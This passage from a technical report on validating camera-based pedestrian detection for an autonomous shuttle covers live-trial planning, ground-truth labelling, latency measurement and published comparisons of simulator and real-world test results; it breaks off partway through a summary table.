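*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, an article on the draft by the simulator company rFpro, presents simulation as an essential part of the evidence that a manufacturer must submit. Simulator companies have an interest in that reading, which is broader than a requirement that virtual tests be credible. Such a requirement applies only to the virtual tests a manufacturer chooses to use.

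Euro NCAP, the European organization that publishes car safety ratings, checks simulations more directly. Under its protocol (Euro NCAP, 2025), a manufacturer first compares its simulation with physical tests and then submits predicted results, and Euro NCAP tests a random selection of them on a real car. The shuttle's team could have an assessor do the same with its simulated passes. Random selection would prevent the team from choosing only scenes that its simulator handles well, and the assessor might catch a false pass even if nothing about the run looked suspicious.

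## Planning and running a limited live video experiment

Twenty hours of live driving can answer only a few questions, so the team has to choose them in advance. The work goes in this order:

1. State the question. A trial can show whether the tracker follows pedestrians by 12 m in all the light and weather of the ODD. It can't show whether the detector is "safe".
2. Freeze the system under test, including the lens, the camera settings and the logging software.
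3. Choose shadow mode, supervised driving or a closed track.
4. Select the sites, times and conditions.
5. Write down the pass criterion, the exclusions, and what the team will do after one miss or several.
6. Record raw video, with a time stamp for each stage of the chain.
7. Label the recordings without looking at the detector's output.
8. Count the results by encounter, separately for each condition.

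The team can drive the shuttle informally before it freezes the system. In *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger describe how engineers at the robot maker Kelo did this with a disinfection robot, which must switch off its ultraviolet lamps when its cameras detect a person. In exploratory tests, the engineers tried to make the robot fail, repaired what they could on the spot and tried again. Once a feature was stable, they moved on to endurance tests with written procedures, which took a full week at a time. For the shuttle, exploratory drives can help the team choose realistic thresholds before it starts counting encounters.

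Kelo's engineers also had trouble keeping track of their results. Over about ten months they listed 1,656 log files, but only 116 of these appeared by name in the test reports. Ortega and colleagues describe matching logs to test cases by hand as laborious and prone to error. The shuttle's software should therefore write its version number, the site and the conditions into every log automatically.

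### Shadow mode, supervised driving or a closed track

| Mode | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open | Risk to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode on campus | How often does the tracker miss people? How long does the chain take to produce a command? | Would the shuttle have stopped in time? | About the same as for any vehicle that a person drives |
| Supervised driving on campus | Does the shuttle slow and stop for people in ordinary traffic? | What would have happened if the safety driver had not intervened? | Depends on how quickly the safety driver reacts |
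| Closed track | Does the shuttle stop for a dummy at a known time and place? | How often do misses occur in service? What unexpected objects turn up? | None to the public if the site is fenced, but some to staff |

In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) note that each scenario on a proving ground takes a lot of work to set up and may still be unrealistic, especially if it involves artificial rain. Public roads provide many different scenarios with little effort for each.

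Supervised driving is riskier than it may seem because the safety driver can't safely wait to see whether the system passes. Vassilev and colleagues cite typical driver reaction times of 0.5–2 s. If the driver takes 1.5 s to notice that the shuttle isn't slowing, it travels 8.3 m in that time at 20 km/h and needs another 5.1 m to stop. He would therefore have to start reacting when the pedestrian is 13.4 m away, but the tracker has until 12 m to find her. At 10 km/h he needs only 5.5 m, but stopping successfully at that speed doesn't show that the shuttle would also stop at 20 km/h.

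The team could use shadow mode for the 20 hours, then test braking at full speed with a dummy on a closed track. It would begin supervised driving only if both results were acceptable. If the safety driver intervenes, staff can still check in the log whether the tracker was following the pedestrian by 12 m, but they should record the braking outcome as unknown.

### Dividing 20 hours among the conditions

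One way to plan the trial is to divide the ODD into conditions and give each a share of the driving hours. Driving whenever staff are free and the weather is dry is easier to arrange, but such *convenience sampling* will mostly test the conditions that are easiest for the detector.

To choose test conditions, Kelo's engineers listed combinations of sensor configuration and distance to a person, marked each as reliable, uncertain or likely to fail, and concentrated on the uncertain ones and their boundaries. A plan like this covers only the factors someone thought to vary. The written person-detection tests all took place in the same room, in natural light, with one person to detect, so they provide no evidence about crowds.

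The shuttle's team might expect the detector to miss more people in low light, in rain and in crowds, where one person can hide another. In the illustrative plans below, the shuttle meets 20 people an hour at quiet times and 60 an hour between lectures. Each plan takes 20 hours and produces 600 encounters. The last two columns show the 95% upper bound on the miss rate in each condition if the detector misses nobody.

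| Condition | Share of encounters in service | Convenience plan | Allocated plan | Bound, convenience | Bound, allocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry, quiet | 41% | 280 (14 h) | 80 (4 h) | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| Day, dry, crowded | 38% | 300 (5 h) | 60 (1 h) | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Day, rain, quiet | 6% | 0 | 60 (3 h) | None | 4.9% |
| Day, rain, crowded | 5% | 0 | 60 (1 h) | None | 4.9% |
| Dusk, dry, quiet | 5% | 20 (1 h) | 80 (4 h) | 14% | 3.7% |
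| Dusk, dry, crowded | 3% | 0 | 90 (1.5 h) | None | 3.3% |
| Dusk, rain, quiet | 1% | 0 | 80 (4 h) | None | 3.7% |
| Dusk, rain, crowded | 1% | 0 | 90 (1.5 h) | None | 3.3% |

The convenience plan includes none of the conditions that make up 16% of encounters in service. If the detector missed everyone in those conditions, the trial could still record no misses. The team therefore can't claim a miss rate below 0.5% in service, even though that is the bound for 600 encounters without a miss.

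The allocated plan is much better at finding such a weakness. Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians at dusk in the rain. The allocated plan includes 170 of these encounters, which gives it a 97% chance of recording at least one miss, while the convenience plan has no chance of recording one.

The allocated plan gives a weaker bound on the overall miss rate. In the worst case consistent with a clean trial, all the misses occur in crowded, dry daylight, which accounts for 38% of service but only 60 encounters in the plan. The overall bound is 0.38 × 4.9%, or about 1.9%. If the team divided its time in proportion to service, the bound would be 0.5%, but only about 12 encounters would be at dusk in the rain. A team that has already tested those conditions thoroughly may prefer the proportional plan. For a first live trial, the allocated plan is more useful because finding a serious weakness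 in one condition matters more than tightening the overall bound.

Three misses at dusk in the rain would be 0.5% of the trial's encounters, but after weighting by the operational profile, they correspond to only about 1 miss in 3,000 encounters in service.

The allocated plan also takes much more calendar time. It needs 5.5 hours at dusk in the rain, which is eight rainy evenings if dusk lasts 45 minutes. If it rains on one evening in four, collecting those hours will take about 32 evenings, and the software has to stay frozen throughout. If the team can't wait that long, it should report fewer encounters and a wider bound for those conditions rather than make up the hours with more dry afternoons.

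### Finding the pedestrians whom the detector missed

A missed pedestrian leaves no detection to check, so the team needs independent ground truth. The table lists the main sources of ground truth, drawn largely from the review by Hoss and colleagues.

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People label the shuttle's own video | No extra hardware | Dirt, darkness or a parked van hides the pedestrian from the labeller too |
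| A second sensor on the shuttle, such as a laser scanner (lidar) | Measures distance directly | Sees from nearly the same position, so it misses the same hidden people |
| A roadside camera or a drone | Can see behind a parked van | Needs careful alignment in time and space; trees can block a drone's view |
| Satellite positioning equipment in a backpack | Accurate to a few centimetres in the open | Covers only volunteers, changes how they look and works poorly near buildings |

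Running a second neural network over the same video takes little extra work, but both networks may miss the same person in a dark coat. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) presents evidence that the errors of simple networks processing the same sensor's data are generally correlated. Its preliminary results also suggest that errors shouldn't be assumed to be independent when the networks use different data sources. A second network can help staff find encounters they overlooked, but it can't replace full human labelling or an independent sensor.

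Labelling 20 hours of video is manageable if staff work by encounter. Two people can each watch all the video at normal speed and mark every encounter, which takes 40 staff hours in total. Labelling ten images from each of the 600 encounters, at 20 seconds an image, adds 33 hours.

Some teams save review time by checking only detections or only moments when the safety driver took over. Suppose that, in a supervised trial with 600 pedestrians, the detector finds five too late and never finds another seven. The safety driver intervenes in only three of these 12 cases because, in the other nine, the pedestrian steps back or has already crossed.

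| What staff review | Misses found | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every encounter in a complete independent record | 12 | 2.0% |
| The detector's output | At most 5 | 0.8% |
| Driver interventions | 3 | 0.5% |

Interventions also give a distorted picture of which errors are common. *Failing to Learn* (2017), a study of how to find missed objects automatically, points out that test drivers notice false detections more easily than missed objects, because the vehicle often stops or swerves for something that isn't there. If staff can't label everything, they should fully label a random half of the sessions. This gives fewer encounters and so a wider bound, but it doesn't favour the misses that someone noticed.

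The independent record will have gaps of its own. If the team has two records, it can estimate how many encounters are absent from both, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose that human labellers find 580 encounters and the lidar finds 540, with 522 on both lists. If the two records are independent, then

estimated total = 580 × 540/522 = 600

The lists contain 598 different encounters, so about two are missing from both. If the detector also missed those two people, a trial that seemed to have no misses had two, and the upper bound rises from 0.5% to about 1%. More than two encounters may be missing from both lists, because a van that hides someone from the labellers probably hides them from the lidar too.

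Staff will also record some false misses by labelling people who aren't there. They should check a random sample of successful encounters as carefully as the misses. If they check only the misses for labelling errors, corrections can only lower the miss rate.

The reference distances are uncertain too. If they may be wrong by 0.4 m, staff can't tell whether the tracker's detection of a pedestrian at 11.8 m passed or failed. The team should report the miss rate twice, once counting all such borderline cases as passes and once counting them as misses.

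### Measuring the delay from light to command

Software time stamps usually don't cover the whole delay, because many systems stamp an image when it reaches the computer, after exposure and transfer. To measure the missing part, staff can place a small lamp in front of the camera and switch it on at random moments, logging each switch with the shuttle's clock. The delay is the time from the switch to the arrival of the first image that shows the light. At 30 images a second, the result can vary by 33 ms depending on when the lamp comes on, so staff should repeat the test at least a hundred times. To measure the whole delay from camera to brake command, they can drop a screen that hides a dummy and time how long the planner takes to send the command.

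The frame rate is a poor substitute for this measurement. Wickramasuriya, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation*, using a small drone with a network that estimates its position relative to a ship. The table shows how the network performed on the onboard computer.

| Set-up | Results per second | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
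| One copy of the network, nothing else running | 5.5 | 0.18 s |
| One copy, with the flight controller running | 4.7 | 0.21 s |
| Four copies in parallel, with the flight controller running | 10.0 | 0.40 s |

Running four copies more than doubled the number of results per second, but each result was almost twice as old. The shuttle would travel 2.2 m during the delay instead of 1.2 m, yet someone who logged only the frame rate would see an improvement. Wi-Fi added another 0.08–0.1 s. The computer's speed also depended on temperature. In one example, output fell from 8.7 to 8.55 results per second over two hours, so at least one of the shuttle's sessions should last as long as a normal shift.

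A delay does less harm when its length is known, because software can correct for it. The drone's software matched each position estimate to the time the image was made, then used motion sensors to calculate how far the drone had moved since. With a total delay of up to about 0.55 s, the drone flew a 7.5 m route out and back indoors and landed, with an average error of 6.6 cm in its estimated position. But the images were rendered, so the test did not cover the effects of camera exposure or dirt on a lens.

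Recording can slow the system down. For example, a two-megapixel camera that stores one byte per pixel could produce 62 MB a second, or about 4.5 TB in 20 hours. The team should measure the system's delay with recording on and off, and move the recording to a separate computer if it increases the delay.

The logs can reveal several other problems, provided that they include the frame number, exposure time and average brightness of every image.

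| Problem | Sign in the logs | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped frames | Frame numbers jump, for example from 1041 to 1045 | Compare the camera's own counter with the number of stored images |
| Late frames | Frame numbers continue normally, but the time from capture to command grows | Check the computer's load and temperature at that moment |
| Clocks out of step | The distance error grows with speed and disappears when everyone stands still | Flash a light in view of both the shuttle's camera and a reference camera at the start and end of the session |
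| Poor exposure | Exposure time reaches its limit while the images get darker, or large areas turn pure white | Look at the original images from those moments |
| Dirty lens | One patch stays blurred or dark as the scene changes, and people are detected later | Photograph a test chart, clean the lens and photograph it again |

If frames 1042 to 1044 are missing, the shuttle travels 0.74 m between the images on either side of the gap. The tracker may bridge a single gap of this length, so staff should check whether gaps coincide with misses before attributing the misses to the network.

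People in the vehicle can't judge the camera's exposure by eye. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes tests by the Swiss company Daedalean and the US Federal Aviation Administration of a vision system that guides small aircraft to a runway. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 ms, so in difficult light its images were darker than the scene looked to people on board. The tests included eighteen approaches over two flights. According to a statement published by AVweb, the system detected one runway that was not in its training data from almost 5 km away. This result is encouraging, but even eighteen successes in eighteen approaches would leave an upper bound of 15% on the failure rate.

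### The NIST stop-sign experiments

Vassilev and colleagues, whose formula gives the shuttle's 12 m stopping distance, combined a large simulated experiment with a very small live one. They used five detectors trained on MS COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR.

For each image, the study set any confidence score below 0.20 to zero and then averaged the five detectors' scores for the stop sign. This average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay at or above that level. The threshold is demanding, because if four detectors each give a score of 0.9 and the fifth finds nothing, the average is only 0.72.

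In the CARLA simulator, the car approached the sign at 30 mph with a stopping distance of 25.55 m. The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, giving 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4). A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather, more obstacles such as trees and bushes, and signs altered with graffiti or patches.

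Many scenarios in the first set caused no difficulty. Fog and a low sun reduced confidence more than any other weather setting, and obstructions delayed detection even in clear weather. The live tests used a car with a camera, lidar and radar, although the study analysed only the camera images. A person drove it towards a stop sign twice, once at 10 mph and once at 25 mph, while someone else stood in front of the sign and partly hid it. The table compares these two runs with three of the simulated failures.

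| Test | Conditions | Stopping distance | Average confidence at that distance | Distance at which confidence finally passed 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Clear weather; an ambulance partly hides the sign | 25.55 m | About 0 | Under 13.55 m |
| Simulator | Rain at night; an ambulance partly hides the sign | 25.55 m | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Simulator | Clear weather; altered colour, contrast and texture of the sign | 25.55 m | 0.40 | About 8 m |
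| Real car, 10 mph | A person partly hides the sign | 6 m | Above 0.75 | About 7 m |
| Real car, 25 mph | A person partly hides the sign | 19 m | About 0 | Just over 13 m |

The 10 mph run would have passed a test of stopping distance alone. Confidence first rose above 0.75 about 28 m from the sign, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m before recovering. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as unsafe because a planner might stop braking when the sign seems to disappear. The shuttle's pass criterion limits gaps in tracking for the same reason.

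In the 25 mph run, all five detectors failed to find the sign until the car was too close to stop comfortably. Their scores differed very little, so a team that uses disagreement between models as a warning would have received none.

Vassilev and colleagues conclude that the simulated findings accurately reflect how robust perception is in the real world. They also describe the real tests as qualitative and acknowledge that this limits how far the numbers generalize. The evidence supports only part of their conclusion. The two runs show that the late detection and sudden losses of confidence seen in the simulator can also occur with a real camera, so an engineer has good reason to take such simulated failures seriously.

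But two runs can't show that these failures are equally common in both settings, or that they happen at the same distances for the same reasons. The live tests varied the speed but not the fog or the height of the sun, so they did not check the main finding from the simulator. This matters because, according to the study, CARLA's weather is notably simplified and its cameras lack the motion blur of real ones. The effect of speed is also uncertain, since there was only one run at each speed and the driver slowed to about 5 mph during the first. Someone stood in front of the sign both times, so there is no unobstructed run to show how much of the problem that person caused.

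The live tests also did not check whether a car would stop, because a person controlled it throughout.

### A drone model tested on real flight video

An earlier study of the ship-landing drone shows what a small amount of real video can add when there is an accurate reference. Wickramasuriya, Lee and Snyder (2024), in *Deep Transformer Network for Monocular Pose Estimation of Shipborne Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, trained the network on 435,000 synthetic images of a US Naval Academy research vessel. They randomly varied the light, textures and waves, and placed people on deck to block parts of the view.

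During development, they found that a network trained on the synthetic images tended to misjudge the camera's height. The simulated sea stretched to the horizon in every direction, but in a real bay the shoreline often hides the horizon. They therefore replaced the background with random patterns in about 102,000 of the images.

In the real test, a pilot flew a drone around the ship in Chesapeake Bay on several days. The drone's camera took five images a second, and satellite positioning equipment on the drone and the ship measured their relative position to within centimetres. The flight results below come from *Vision-in-the-loop Simulation for Deep Monocular Pose Estimation of UAV in Ocean Environment* (2025), a later paper on the same network.

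| | Synthetic test images | Real flight images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum range | 25 m | 18.2 m |
| Average position error | 0.204 m | 0.089–0.177 m |
| Position error relative to range | 0.8% | 0.66–0.97% |
| Average orientation error | 0.91° | 1.1–4.0° |

Position estimates were about as accurate on real images as on synthetic ones, allowing for the shorter range, but orientation errors were up to four times as large. A single overall score could have hidden this difference. The 2024 paper's abstract gives the position error as 1.0% of the distance to the ship, but its introduction gives it as about 2% of the range.

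Wickramasuriya and colleagues chose difficult images for the flight test, including overexposed ones. This makes the small position errors more impressive, but an average over selected images doesn't estimate the error on an ordinary flight. The test covered a single type of ship, and a person controlled the drone, so it couldn't show whether the network's estimates were good enough for landing. In the 2026 indoor flights, the network's estimates did guide the drone, but the images were rendered. Because the two experiments tested real images and closed-loop flight separately, they don't show how the drone would land on a ship using its own camera.

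## How well simulator results have matched tests on real hardware

To find out how far to trust a simulator's results, a team has to run the same tests in the simulator and on the physical system and count how often the outcomes agree. Few researchers publish such counts. Only eight of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues report a pass/fail rate or a disengagement rate (how often the human driver has to take over). Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend counting all four outcomes of paired tests: passes in both settings, failures in both, passes only in simulation, and passes only on the physical system. The comparisons below use different vehicles, sensors and definitions of failure, so averaging their percentages would mean little.

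### Faults that appeared only in the laboratory

The TIGARS project ran early tests on a golf cart that sets its speed using YOLO (a neural network that detects people and vehicles), distances from a stereo camera, and a lidar. Bloomfield and colleagues describe two set-ups. In one, the software drove a simulated cart along a virtual road. In the other, the real cart stood on rollers that let its wheels turn while it stayed in place, and staff put a panel in front of it with a picture of a person or a car.

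The simulator couldn't keep up with real time. Its lidar model was too slow at full detail, so the engineers kept only the 30° directly ahead. Even on a powerful computer, the simulator completed only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, so it fell further behind as a test went on. The length of each processing cycle also varied between tests, so the engineers could not repeat a test exactly. Aligning the time stamps with the slowest input solved only part of the problem. If the cart braked later after a software update, they couldn't tell whether the update or the simulator's timing was the cause.

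The laboratory tests exposed three problems that had not occurred in the simulator:

- YOLO detected the car on the panel so rarely that tests of following another vehicle were almost impossible.
- After a single brake command, the cart had to stop completely before it could accelerate again.
- The lidar missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot or misjudged their distance, although the cart's safety monitor relied on it to cover that area.

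The second problem mattered because the distance estimates were inconsistent from one image to the next. An object at a fixed, safe distance sometimes seemed too close, and one such error was enough to stop the cart. Bloomfield and colleagues propose braking only after several brake signals in a row, but this would delay the response. On the shuttle, waiting for three images instead of one would add 67 ms, or 37 cm of travel.

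First, the test with the real camera gives weak evidence about how well the cart detects cars, because the camera was pointed at a picture of the back of a car on a white panel. YOLO often labelled the whole panel a bed, and it labelled some of the laboratory equipment a fridge. The virtual road may have been a more realistic test of vehicle detection, because it showed vehicles on a road.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest printing the car on a road background, or discarding the "bed" label, since YOLO often output "car" as well with lower confidence. Discarding the label might make the panel test work, but it wouldn't show whether the detector recognizes actual cars. The small room also distorted the results, because the engineers had to scale down the distances. The stereo camera's measurements varied widely because objects were closer than the cart's specification had assumed.

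Bloomfield and colleagues don't give the number of runs, so the tests provide a list of faults but no estimate of how often the simulator was wrong. The simulator revealed one weakness that also appeared in the laboratory, the wide scatter in stereo distances to nearby objects. It did not reveal the blind spot or the braking behaviour, which Bloomfield and colleagues attribute to the bought-in equipment behaving differently from how the team had assumed it would.

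### Simulated failures repeated on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used a simulator to choose tests for a full-size car, then ran them at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in California. The car had a lidar, three cameras and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 cm. It ran Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo detected obstacles by processing lidar data with neural networks, so the results are not evidence about camera-based detection.

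In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The simulator varied when she started, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. A test was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe.

Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests for the track, where a motorized platform pulled a dummy across the road. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals, calculated assuming the runs were independent.

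| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | 95% interval for the unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 24% to 91% |
| Passed, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 (10%) | 0.3% to 45% |
| Passed clearly | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0% to 52% |
| All passes | 5 | 15 | 1 (6.7%) | 0.2% to 32% |

One of the five unsafe runs in the first row ended in a collision. Of the 15 runs in the last row, 14 (93.3%) stayed safe. If tests that failed in simulation were no more dangerous on the track than tests that passed, and the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But runs of the same test tend to have similar results. Both tests that failed in simulation had at least one unsafe run on the track, as did one of the other five. With only seven tests, chance would produce that pattern one time in seven. The simulator probably identified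 the riskier tests, but the evidence is weaker than 23 independent runs would provide.

Individual track runs could differ greatly from the simulation. One test passed in simulation with a minimum distance of 5.85 m between the car and the dummy. In three runs on the track, the minimum distances were 1.94 m, 5.73 m and 6.36 m. Another test produced minimum distances from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five track runs. Some of this variation came from the track tests rather than the simulator. For example, staff had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

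Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings from each run. The real and simulated paths still differed more than the repeated simulations differed from each other. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope precisely.

Even a perfect simulator would not match every track run. If a test has an unsafe outcome 62.5% of the time both on the track and in the simulator, a single run in each will give the same result only 53% of the time. The team should therefore repeat each test in both settings and compare how often the outcome is unsafe.

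The same verdict can also have different causes. Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data and identified likely causes for all six unsafe runs. In four, the planner switched between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking her. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that she would walk around the car. Only the collision came from a perception failure, when Apollo did not detect her for at least a second. Planning caused another unsafe run of the same test. The study therefore contains just one failure relevant to assessing learned perception, and it involved lidar.

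Choosing tests this way finds failures on the track efficiently, but it doesn't show how many the simulator missed. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated tests failed. If 62.5% of those were unsafe in reality, the simulator would have correctly flagged about 16 unsafe cases. If only 1% of the other 1,268 were unsafe in reality, it would have missed about 13.

The 15 track runs can't show whether 1% or 20% of the simulated passes would be unsafe on the track. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is below 1% would take 299 runs, all of them safe, of tests drawn at random from the simulated passes. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half-day for about 25 runs, so 299 runs would take about 12 half-days after the set-up.

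### Similar totals from different failures

Small vehicles make it practical to collect many more pairs. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used the Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale car with a camera. It drove at up to 1.4 m/s around an indoor track 11 m long and 52 cm wide. They built a simulated copy of the track from a high-resolution photograph.

Stocco and colleagues tested the lane-keeping networks DAVE-2, Chauffeur (which Ul Haq and colleagues also tested) and Epoch. Under normal conditions, all three completed 50 laps in the simulator and 50 on the real track without leaving the track. Stocco and colleagues then applied 19 artificial corruptions, each at five strengths, to the camera images while the car was driving. Each network drove one lap per combination in the simulator and one on the real track, giving 285 pairs of laps. A lap counts as a failure in the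 table if the car left the track, even briefly.

| Corruption | Laps in each setting | Failed in simulator | Failed on real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 (75%) | 43 (72%) |
| Blur | 75 | 54 (72%) | 62 (83%) |
| Weather | 60 | 56 (93%) | 53 (88%) |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 45 | 27 (60%) | 38 (84%) |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 15 (33%) | 10 (22%) |
| All | 285 | 197 (69%) | 206 (72%) |

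The totals are close only because differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. The simulator produced too few failures under blur and under changes in brightness, contrast or saturation, and slightly too many under the other corruptions. Failures were also less serious in simulation, where the car left the track without recovering on 53% of laps, compared with 67% for the real car.

Stocco and colleagues list 86 simulated passes and the results of the matching real laps. The real car failed on 25 of those laps (29%). Other counts in the paper give 88 simulated passes with corrupted images, so the four outcomes below are approximate and assume that all 86 passes belong to the corruption tests.

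| | Passed on real track | Failed on real track |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulator | 61 | 25 |
| Failed in simulator | 18 | 181 |

The simulator's verdict matched the real car's in 242 of 285 pairs, or 85%, but a simulator that failed every lap would have matched in 72%.

Stocco and colleagues ran 36 further pairs of laps with an *adversarial perturbation*, a pattern calculated to push the steering to one side. This time there were more failures in the simulator than on the real track, 32 compared with 22. No attack had a worse result on the real car than in the simulator, so ten of the 32 simulated failures were false alarms. They suggest that natural variation in real images weakens the attack, and conclude that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone. That conclusion is too strong, because only four attacked laps passed in the simulator, so the simulator could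 have missed a failure in only those four.

Their design has two other limits. They trained a separate version of each network for each setting, using 30 simulated laps for the simulator and 30 real laps for the real car. The two settings therefore tested different systems, so some of the disagreement may come from the training rather than the simulator. The corruptions were artificial in both settings, and artificial fog can be a poor guide to real fog.

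The result also depended on the measure. The distributions of steering angles in simulation and on the real car were statistically indistinguishable, but those of lane position differed. The real car followed a less smooth path, with sharper and more frequent corrections.

### Using uncertainty to choose physical tests

Stocco and colleagues also used the 86 simulated passes to check whether doubtful passes can be identified from the simulator alone. They ran the network several times on each image, switching off random parts of the network each time. If the steering angles varied widely, they took the network to be uncertain.

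| Uncertainty in simulation | Simulated passes | Failed on real track |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 42 | 21 (50%) |
| Below the median | 44 | 4 (9%) |

A team with little track time would therefore do well to start with the uncertain passes. Skipping the others, as Stocco and colleagues propose, is riskier. They report missing only 5% of severe failures, but they got that figure by dividing the four missed failures by all 86 passes. The four make up 19% of the 21 failures in which the car left the track and could not return. Stocco and colleagues also estimate that their method would save about 13 hours, but skipping 44 tests at their stated average of five minutes each would save less than four hours.

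The method also needs a check on new data, because Stocco and colleagues chose uncertainty after finding that position in the lane did not work on the same laps. The shuttle team could use a measure like this to decide which closed-track tests to run first, while still including some low-uncertainty passes chosen at random.

### Separating errors in the images from errors in the motion

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) also used a Donkey Car, but they tested two driving systems, keeping each unchanged in every setting. Only one used learned perception, a DAVE-2 network that steered from camera images and had been trained on real ones. The other used fixed rules to group nearby depth-sensor points into obstacles, then planned a path around them.

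The study compared the simulator and the real world with two intermediate set-ups. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, the real car drove but received simulated sensor data. In *mixed reality*, it received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Route and system | Real world | Simulator | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
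|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, depth sensor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, depth sensor | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| New room, depth sensor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

On the easy route, obstacles stood on straight sections with plenty of warning, and every set-up produced the correct result. On the hard route, with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, the camera system failed in the simulator but drove safely in reality, while the depth-sensor system passed in the simulator but failed half its real runs. Anyone using the simulator results to choose between the two would have picked the worse system for that route.

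In the intermediate set-ups, the camera system still failed when the real car supplied the motion but the images were simulated, and it stopped failing when the images were mostly real. The simulated images therefore probably caused the failures. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the depth-sensor system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, the system passed all eight runs in both the simulator and the real world, which suggests that obstacle detection caused the real-world failures.

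The simulator's vehicle model was also inaccurate. With identical steering commands, the real car turned left with a radius of 1.79 m and the simulated car with a radius of 0.98 m. This error did not change the verdict when the planner had the true obstacle positions, probably because a closed-loop system can correct its steering as it drives.

With the depth sensor, vehicle-in-the-loop testing produced two failures out of eight, which was closer to the four in the real tests than the simulator's none. But the car hit a different obstacle and left its lane in a different place than in the real tests, so these results would have led the team to investigate the wrong part of the route.

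In the new room, the camera system faced backgrounds absent from its training and failed every real run. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the three passes in the simulator to its static visuals, which probably hid the change of surroundings. The same could happen to the shuttle at a new stop if the simulator shows the road correctly but not the background.

These samples are small. If the depth-sensor system's failure rate were the same in simulation and reality, all four failures would fall among the eight real runs about 4% of the time. The corresponding probability is 5% for the three camera failures in the new room and 0.4% for the hard route with the camera, so the hard route provides the strongest evidence of a difference. The matching "4 of 8" in mixed reality and the real world is encouraging, but each result is compatible with a failure rate from 16% to 84%.

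Mixed reality also has weaknesses. The real and virtual outlines overlapped well with a single virtual obstacle 1.2 m ahead, scoring 0.90 out of 1, but the score fell to 0.29 with two obstacles side by side at 1.6 m. Alignment was worst towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping off the pavement first appears.

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the driving software on the same workstation in every setting to keep delays comparable, so their experiment could not reveal timing faults like those of the golf-cart simulator.

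### How far results from small cars apply

Both Donkey Car studies used simple indoor tracks without moving pedestrians. The 2025 paper notes that a scaled car may not reproduce a full-size car's suspension or weight distribution, and that its simulator's limited realism may have exaggerated the differences. It describes similar problems, though of a different size, as likely with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, but does not test this.

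The same delay can affect lane keeping more in a small car than in the full-size shuttle. In 100 ms, a small car at 1.4 m/s travels 14 cm, or 27% of the width of its 52 cm track. The shuttle travels 56 cm in that time, or 16% of an assumed lane width of 3.5 m. A failure percentage from a small car shouldn't be applied to the shuttle, but the kinds of simulator errors found with the small car are worth looking for on a full-size vehicle.

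### Simulators that learn from recordings

None of the simulators in these comparisons used a neural network to generate the driving scenes. A simulator that does so needs the same physical checks, plus a test in which the vehicle drives differently than in the recordings. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues points out that such a simulator can match recorded images without being accurate once the vehicle leaves the recorded path. To test this, the shuttle's team could pull a dummy across a closed road, have the shuttle brake later than in any recording, and check whether the simulator predicts what the detector does.

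The review describes VISTA 2.0, a simulator that generates sensor data from recorded drives, and notes that its developers also deployed a trained system on a full-size vehicle. A successful drive of this kind shows that training in the simulator was useful, but not how many failures the simulator would miss when used for testing. Agreement between two simulators can't replace physical tests either, since both may leave out the same effect.

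### Missed failures, false alarms and ranking

The table summarizes the results. It leaves out the NIST stop-sign study because two live runs are too few to estimate any of these quantities.

| Comparison | Missed real failures | False alarms | Agreement in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf cart (Bloomfield and colleagues) | Three problems; no rate | No count | Not tested |
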